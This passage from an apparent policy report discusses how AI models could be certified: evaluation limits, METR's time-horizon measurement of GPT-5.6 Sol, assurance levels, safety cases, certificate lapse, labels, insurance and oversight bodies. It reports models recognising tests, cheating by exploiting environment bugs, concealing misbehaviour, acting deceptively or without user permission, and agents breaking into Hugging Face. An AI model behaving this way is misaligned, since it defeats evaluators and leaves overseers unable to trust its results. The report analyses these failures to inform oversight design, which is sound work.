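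A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR also learned that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Most certification schemes treat fewer faults as an improvement, but here the assessor would also need to know how the developer removed them. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation shortly before release can't reveal this.

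Some failures appear only after a model has passed its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that OpenAI let some of its staff use. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. An outside certifier using the old tests would have missed the failures too.

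Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models complete nearly every task in a test, a stronger model gets much the same score, so assessors need harder tasks, which take longer to write and run. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### The number METR would not stand behind

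METR ran into several of these problems at once when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" in June 2026. To find a model's horizon, METR gives it software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep running.

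By METR's count, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The model's test result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
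| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats has not done what the task asked, so failure seems the right score, but that score understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

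METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under the other two, so whoever chose the rule would have decided the outcome.

METR did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the model did not reach even "High" for self-improvement, the level below Critical. METR's published conclusion therefore supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's, and a reader told only that an outside evaluator agreed with OpenAI could easily miss the difference.

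OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Four levels of assurance

When assessors can't give a reliable number, they can still tell readers how thorough their assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depend on investment.

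| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a little private information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between the company's documents and its practice | Already |
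| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to the model's internals, logs, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
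| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware itself | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their estimates for the two highest levels look optimistic, because the same paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult in January 2026 and AAL-4 as infeasible.

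METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fits AAL-1. OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a version without guardrails, and answered some questions about its practices in writing. METR's team at Anthropic has access closer to AAL-2. At AAL-2, auditors must also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors.

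The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could find at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies start to advertise their levels, buyers could easily mistake AAL-3 for a safety grade or confuse it with Anthropic's ASL-3.

### Safety cases and who accepts them

A certificate that a risk is acceptable needs what other industries call a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the method has since spread to fields such as defence and health care.

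A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Under this claim, they address two dangers, that the model only pretends to share its developers' aims and that it could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. For each danger, they argue that the developer has controls in place during development, at release and afterwards. A critic can attack a particular step, for example by accepting a test result but denying that it shows the weapons risk is under control.

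*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it gets harder to make as models improve. The argument from trustworthiness must account for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

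Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from engineering but left out much of the method. Safety cases for AI usually try to show, just before release, that testers can't find dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers rely not only on tests but on a record of careful decisions from the first design onwards, and they keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft is scrapped. Without that record, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

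Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection, which the paper also reports. He thinks safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case exists to collect evidence throughout development. That answers part of the objection, but a company that must argue for safety still has a reason to look harder for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence. An outsider whose acceptance the company needs can correct for that, if the outsider is free to refuse.

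In established industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after precautions. British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For most hazards, the owner's decision is not final. Since 1992, for instance, operators of Britain's offshore oil and gas installations have needed the regulator to accept their safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that if a regulator were to evaluate safety cases for AI, somebody would also have to decide which harms count. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety cases to catastrophes, so under their approach a model that damages its users' mental health could still have a sound safety case.

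OpenAI has recently begun to use safety cases for its own decisions. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls the full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

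*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks in OpenAI's process for approving training runs. Someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause the training runs that depend on it.

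OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These are serious checks, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Apollo is testing claims about whether models subvert their developers, so its assessment could undermine part of a safety case. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, but it has no power to reject the case. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to having a veto, since their warnings could lead the government to stop a model.

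### When should a certificate lapse?

Most certificates run for a fixed term, with surveillance audits during that term. That suits a management system of the kind ISO/IEC 42001 covers, which changes slowly. A model and the system around it can change much faster. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the surrounding system, such as new tools, looser filters, different standing instructions or a rule that sends some users to another model. After such changes, the audit no longer describes what customers use, even if the company has not changed the model itself.

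Safeguards inside the company change too. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring described the system in July. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by 1 October OpenAI had added safeguards and resumed training its most advanced models. A certificate for the July system, favourable or not, would have been out of date by then.

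Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for the behaviour of the live product. Each certificate would list the conditions on which it depends. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

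Nobody has settled which changes to an AI model are material. OpenAI has a rule of its own in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how it meets European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Those are sensible triggers, but OpenAI judges whether they apply. A certifier would need triggers that an outsider can observe, and they could depend on what the certificate covers:

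- **Further training** should end the validity of test results, because training a model for one skill can change how it behaves elsewhere.
- **New tools or permissions** should end findings about safeguards and acceptable risk, even if the model is the same. A test of the model without tools could stand.
- **Changes to filters, standing instructions or routing** should reopen findings about safeguards.
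- **A new group of users or a new purpose** should reopen the conclusion about risk. A risk that is acceptable in an office may not be in a hospital.
- **A newly discovered attack** should suspend a finding that the safeguard works, although nothing about the product has changed.

A certificate for one version of a model doesn't cover a later version just because the names are similar. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the newer model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without the user's permission.

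A rule that voided the certificate after every change would also be too strict, because a company might delay an urgent security fix to keep its certificate. The EU AI Act partly solves this for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider described in its documentation at the first assessment do not trigger another one. A certifier could agree on a similar list of expected changes with an AI developer, and allow emergency fixes to be reviewed afterwards.

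Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A company that had a new model audited every two months would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. Auditors will want to save money by checking only what has changed, which works if they compare each version with the one that had the full audit. If they compare it with the previous version, small declines in safety add up. For example, if each version is allowed to fail 20% more often than the last, the failure rate could almost triple after six updates (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

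### A model certified in January and updated in March

Suppose a company releases version 1 of an office assistant on 15 January. An assessor certifies it for a year, with a surveillance check due in July. On 10 March the company replaces it with version 1.1, which has had further training to make it better at writing code and can now open web pages. The filter that blocks dangerous requests is unchanged.

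| What the assessor found in January | Does it hold for version 1.1? | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its release procedure | Only for the January release | Check the records of the March release |
| The model wrongly answered 10 of 2,000 dangerous requests, or 0.5%, against a limit of 1% | No, because the company has trained the model further | Repeat the test in full |
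| Three experts failed to get past the filter in two weeks | No, because attackers can now hide instructions in web pages | Attack the system again, mainly through web pages |
| The risk is acceptable for office work | No, because it depended on the other findings | Decide again once the new results are in |

The assessor repeats the refusal test, and version 1.1 fails because it wrongly answers 30 of the 2,000 requests, or 1.5%. A shorter test might have missed the problem. With only 200 requests and the same failure rate, the assessor would have about a one in five chance of seeing at most one wrong answer, which would look as good as January's result.

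Under an ordinary fixed-term certificate, perhaps nobody would have run this test until July. For four months, customers would have relied on a certificate for a version they were no longer using. With live certification, a public register would have shown from 10 March that version 1.1 was under review, and customers who needed a certified product could have stayed on version 1 if the company still offered it. If the company had told the assessor about the update in February, the assessor could have found the problem before release.

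The company corrects the fault and submits version 1.2, which wrongly answers 12 of the 2,000 test requests, or 0.6%. Before accepting this result, the assessor needs to know whether the company trained the model on those requests. If it did, version 1.2 may have learned to refuse them and still answer others like them, so the assessor should use a list that the company has not seen. If version 1.2 passes that test and withstands the new attacks, the assessor can certify it. The certificate should still expire on 15 January, because otherwise a company could put off the next full assessment indefinitely by updating its model often.

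## Do buyers, insurers and the public act on AI safety labels?

A public register could show that version 1.1 of an office assistant is under review, but it would protect only customers who read it and act on it. Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether people say they would trust an AI system more if it had a label. Purchasing rules and insurance policies are better evidence of what a label is worth, because somebody loses money if the label is wrong.

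### What people say about labelled AI

In an early Swiss experiment, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each respondent chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated both from 0 to 100. Respondents then learned about the Digital Trust Label, developed by a Swiss foundation, which requires an audit against 35 criteria. They rated the same two uses again, knowing that the AI had earned the label.

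| Average rating | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These effects are small to medium by statistical convention. Even with the label, people trusted AI in high-stakes uses less than they trusted unlabelled AI in low-stakes ones. The study also had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label. People who have just read about a label can guess what the researchers hope to find, so the true effect may be smaller.

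Later experiments showed the label to only some of the participants. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them on fictional systems, including one called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. The first two had 128 and 232 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. A label raised people's stated intention to use MyJob by about one point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by more than two in the second. In the third, which had a representative British sample of 846 people, the increase was only about half a point.

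Even half a point may overstate a label's effect in a shop. In the third experiment, the researchers told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". Sellers don't normally point out that a product lacks a label, so the measured gap combines a reward for having the label with a penalty for not having it. The researchers also report that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. If that happens in real markets, a careful company that doesn't buy a certificate could lose customers to a careless one that does.

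*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust in AI unchanged, but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Similarly, *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, found that students trusted materials labelled "expert-verified" because they knew the checker from their tutorials. Labels from AI certifiers that few people have heard of should therefore raise trust less.

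People also disagree about who should issue labels. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), preferences were mixed between self-certification and third-party certification. One interviewee wanted something centralised so that nobody could "make up their own label".

### What people do

People who say they trust a hypothetical system don't have to act on that trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real choice by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no quality information. Another got one with a certificate from TÜV, the testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections. A third got one mathematically proven to follow clients' wishes about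 risk, and the last got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount handed over |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| AI with TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| AI with mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,700 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant for either trust or money. The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect, and the money was imaginary. The wording may also have mattered, because the description of the TÜV certificate said that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. If that warning removed the certificate's effect, other certificates may raise trust only when customers don't read such warnings.

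Warnings have a similar problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. A label that only disclosed the use of AI made no measurable difference. Two stronger labels, about the sycophancy and its effects, made people trust the system slightly less and say they were less likely to return. These reductions were between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that anything under 0.15 was too small to matter. The labels did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice, so people can rate a system lower and still follow its suggestions.

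### Do people trust labels more than they should?

Some evidence suggests that buyers, insurers and the public do act on AI safety labels. De Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, and the longer label raised trust by roughly another half point. Participants learned what the label was supposed to cover, but not how often MyJob made mistakes. In the Swiss interviews, only two of the 12 people thought the criterion "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

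People may also overestimate how well they understand a system. In the German study, those with the mathematically proven adviser felt they understood how it worked better than those with no information did (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). They had read that a computer had checked the adviser's results, which is a reason to rely on it but explains little about how it chooses investments.

Using a system can correct the impression left by a misleading label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 study by Magdalena Wischnewski and others, describes 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used the system, a certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered much more than the certificate. Users of a certified system that performed badly felt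 more let down and so trusted it less. But the certificate also made people more likely to accept correct advice from an unreliable system, so it didn't simply make them careless.

This correction works only when users can see the failures. Someone who uses an AI to count bacteria finds out within minutes if it counts badly, but someone who buys a chatbot certified not to help terrorists will probably never learn whether the certificate was right, because the failure would happen in somebody else's conversation. Labels for catastrophic risk therefore need checks that don't rely on customers' experience.

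*Verified, not generated* warns that as the volume of AI material grows, the checking behind a label may become cursory while the label stays the same, and people who rely on the label will check less themselves. The paper recommends recording who checked what, and when, much like the public register of AI certificates described above.

### Cybersecurity labels for household devices

AI labels have little history, but some household devices have carried cybersecurity labels for several years. In October 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates products such as Wi-Fi routers and smart cameras from one to four stars.

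| Level | What the product must have | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as unique default passwords and software updates | The manufacturer declares it |
| 2 | Level 1, plus secure design, including an assessment of likely threats | The manufacturer declares it |
| 3 | Level 2, plus an analysis of the software for known weaknesses | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Level 3, plus structured attempts to break in | An approved laboratory |

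The levels combine self-declaration and third-party assessment in one scale, which keeps the entry level cheap. But shoppers may not realise that two and three stars differ in who did the checking as well as in how strict it was. A label is valid for up to three years, and only while the manufacturer supports the product with security updates. An AI label could copy this rule, but three years is far too long for a model.

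More than 200 products had labels by the end of 2022, which shows that manufacturers took part but doesn't show that shoppers cared. Singapore made Level 1 compulsory for Wi-Fi routers in 2021, so router makers had to meet it whether or not customers looked at the stars. This requirement gave the scheme a base of products that a purely voluntary label would have had to attract one by one.

In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the Cyber Trust Mark, a purely voluntary label for wireless household devices. It conditionally approved 11 companies to run the labelling, according to an FCC (2026) notice, and chose one of them, the testing company UL Solutions, to lead the programme.

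The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions stepped down as lead administrator in December. Anne Neuberger, who had been President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, disputed the investigation and argued that the FCC could have avoided the delay by simply requiring the company to test only outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026).

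In April 2026 the FCC chose a replacement, the non-profit ioXt Alliance, and officials promised "a greater emphasis on national security" (FCC, 2026). Labelled products were still far from reaching shops. According to *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026), staff were reviewing UL Solutions' initial recommendations and would then ask for public comment. The government will not pay for any of the work. The label administrators, including ioXt, must share the lead administrator's costs, so they have to spend money before any manufacturer has paid them for a label.

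An AI label in the United States could stall for the same reasons. It would depend on a few testing companies with international business, and a new government could change the criteria for accepting them. Nobody knows whether American shoppers would have acted on the Cyber Trust Mark, because the programme ran into trouble before they could.

### Certificates as a condition of purchase

Purchasing departments can turn a voluntary certificate into a practical requirement, even for suppliers that doubt its value. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts, such as those that involve personal information, to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials or show equivalent protections. In the basic version, a company answers questions about its security and a certifier reviews the answers. In Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests the company's systems.

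The EU's 2014 procurement directive limits when public buyers can require a particular label. The label's criteria must concern the thing being bought, and outsiders must be able to verify them objectively. All interested groups must have been able to take part in developing the label, and any company must be able to apply for it. Its requirements must have been set by a third party over which the applicant "cannot exercise a decisive influence". The buyer must also accept equivalent labels.

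These rules would bar a tender from asking for "ASL-3 or better", because Anthropic writes that scale itself. ISO/IEC 42001 meets the independence requirement, but it certifies a company's management, so a buyer would have to explain how it relates to the chatbot being bought. A buyer could avoid this problem by asking for evidence directly, such as a test report on the version it will receive. The directive allows buyers to ask for test reports from accredited bodies, but few of these bodies can yet test the most important properties of an AI model.

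American federal buyers have mostly accepted developers' own documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to ask for items such as an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Developers write all of these themselves. The documents show an agency what the developer claims and may help the agency sue over a false statement, but they don't involve an outside assessor.

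Private companies can require whatever certificates they like from suppliers. Microsoft, for example, has named ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence for some suppliers of AI systems. Large customers can spread a certificate quickly, because one big contract may justify the cost for a small supplier. The supplier then has a reason to get the certificate as cheaply as possible, and the customer's staff may only check that it exists. A purchase requirement shows that a buyer acts on the label, but the buyer may want a file to show its own auditors rather than a safe product.

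### How an insurer could use a certificate

An insurer could make certification a condition of cover, or it could drop an exclusion or charge less for certified companies. The discount should depend on how well the certificate separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

In the earlier invented example, 700 of 1,000 AI systems are safe and the assessor passes 95% of the safe ones. Suppose that each year a safe system has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss and an unsafe one has a 10% chance. Without certificates, the expected annual loss is $37,000 per system. An insurer has to charge at least that much, before adding its own costs.

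| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Expected loss, certified system | Expected loss, uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14,000 | $90,000 |
| 60% | $29,000 | $80,000 |
| 95% | $37,000 | $37,000 |

An insurer could charge a company certified by the strict assessor less than half the ordinary premium and still break even, but it would lose money on any discount for a company certified by the most lenient one. Because insurers pay claims, they have a reason to find out how strict the assessor is, and few other users of certificates do.

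But the insurer needs to estimate the 1% and the 10%, and it has few claims from AI agents to use. It also faces the risk of many losses at once. If 5,000 customers build on the same model and somebody discovers a way to hijack it, all 5,000 may claim in the same week. Certifying each customer separately would not remove that risk.

In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber insurance policy because the customer had said it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and, according to Travelers, mostly did not. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that let its AI certificate lapse, or gave its assessor false information, could lose its cover in the same way. This would punish the company but could also leave injured people with nobody able to pay them.

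Cyber Essentials certification comes with free cyber insurance for many small British companies. The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This probably overstates the certificate's effect, because companies that get one are likely to be more careful anyway. An insurer can still offer certified companies a discount, even if the certificate didn't make them more careful.

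### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Large insurers have moved faster to exclude AI than to reward certificates. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically exempt a company from these exclusions.

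The insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model itself before it offers cover. If a chatbot's answers were 95% correct when assessed and later only 85% correct, the customer could claim for resulting losses. Armilla needs that first measurement to define the loss, and a certificate for good management would not provide it.

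The company behind AIUC-1 sells certification and insurance together, and promises that certified agents become insurable. If another insurer pays the claims, the company has little more reason to be strict than any other certificate seller. Premiums would be the best public evidence of whether certification indicates lower risk. If an insurer with no stake in the scheme published a lower price for certified agents and kept offering it after several years of claims, that would be stronger evidence than any survey about trust.

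### Grades no developer asked for

Some outside groups assess AI companies without being invited to. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives companies American school grades twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each area and gave written reasons, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

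| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

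The letter grades make small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02 points. The institute also added two indicators to this edition, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't always mean that a company behaved worse.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached danger limits, and they gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

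The index rates companies, so a buyer can't use it to tell whether one of Anthropic's models is safer than another. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores are not certifications of how safely models perform in use. Companies also score higher for openness. This is reasonable up to a point, because outsiders can't credit precautions they don't know about, but a company with good private safeguards and poor public documents will get a bad grade.

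Two indicators are harder to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could run excellent safety tests and disagree with that statement. Both are among ten indicators in one of six areas, so they can't explain an F, but they give a company with a bad grade an easy reason to dismiss the grade.

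Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, which suggests that they care at least a little about the result. It is much harder to show that the index changes what they do. The institute advised OpenAI and others to strengthen outside checks, and in September the leading companies promised embedded evaluators. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by then, and the break-in is a far more likely reason for the promise.

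The Future of Life Institute receives no fee or access that OpenAI could withdraw. But it relies on published material and whatever companies choose to tell it, so it knows much less about Anthropic than METR does.

A similar rating scheme for cars had more success. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme with government support, published its first results. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four within months. The Rover 100, an ageing design, got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. Euro NCAP could buy the cars it tested, and families who disliked a result could choose a different car. The Future of Life Institute cannot buy an unreleased model, and many of its indicators require judgement, whereas Euro NCAP had measurements.

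The institute could still give its grades more authority by publishing each reviewer's grades, which would show whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split, and by dropping the two indicators that concern the institute itself. A purchasing department or insurer would then have to decide that the grades are good enough to use. Either might do better to start with the questionnaire answers, because a buyer can write a specific answer into a contract and hold the company to it.

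## Which other institutions could grant recognition?

The Future of Life Institute can give an AI company an F, but nobody has to act on the grade. Some institutions in other industries can stop an auditor from working, a drug from going on sale or a ship from getting insurance. Five designs, most of them borrowed from those industries, could create institutions with similar power in the AI industry.

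### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the expertise to turn laws about AI into technical requirements. Standards bodies have more expertise, but Hadfield and Clark, like critics of the EU's system, object that relying on these bodies leaves political choices to unelected committees. Gillian Hadfield advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate.

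One proposed solution is to divide the work between governments and private regulators. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators and requires every company in the field to hire one. Each private regulator develops its own requirements and tests, and can fine the companies that hire it.

The companies pay their regulators and can switch to cheaper ones. In theory they cannot switch to laxer ones, because the government licenses only regulators whose methods achieve the required outcomes. The government also keeps checking the regulators' results, for instance by sampling banks' transactions to see how much money laundering a regulator missed. A regulator that falls short can lose its licence.

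Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of an advanced model must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" that attackers cannot get such help from a model, and would license companies whose work justifies that confidence.

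Self-driving cars have accidents often enough to show which of their regulators are doing badly, but biological attacks are too rare to show this about regulators of AI. Suppose that a strict regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has a 90% chance. The government could learn almost nothing from such a record about which regulator deserved a licence. It would have to test models itself to find what the regulators had missed, which takes expertise that governments are assumed to lack.

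Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other risks. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they may provide too little business to support competing regulators. A private regulator might help its clients cheat, and the government might spend too little on catching it. They cite the rating agencies before 2008 and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as warnings.

How the government rewards regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models regulators and AI companies as players in a game whose incentives a government sets. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, and recommends rewarding them unless they miss something they should have caught. To apply that rule, the government must again find out for itself what the regulators missed.

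### An overseer of auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another's work, much as accreditors still do. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review. That summer Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers must fund the board through a levy, so they cannot punish a strict inspector by withholding money.

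Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The law requires a public report on each inspection. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration, and an unregistered firm cannot audit listed companies.

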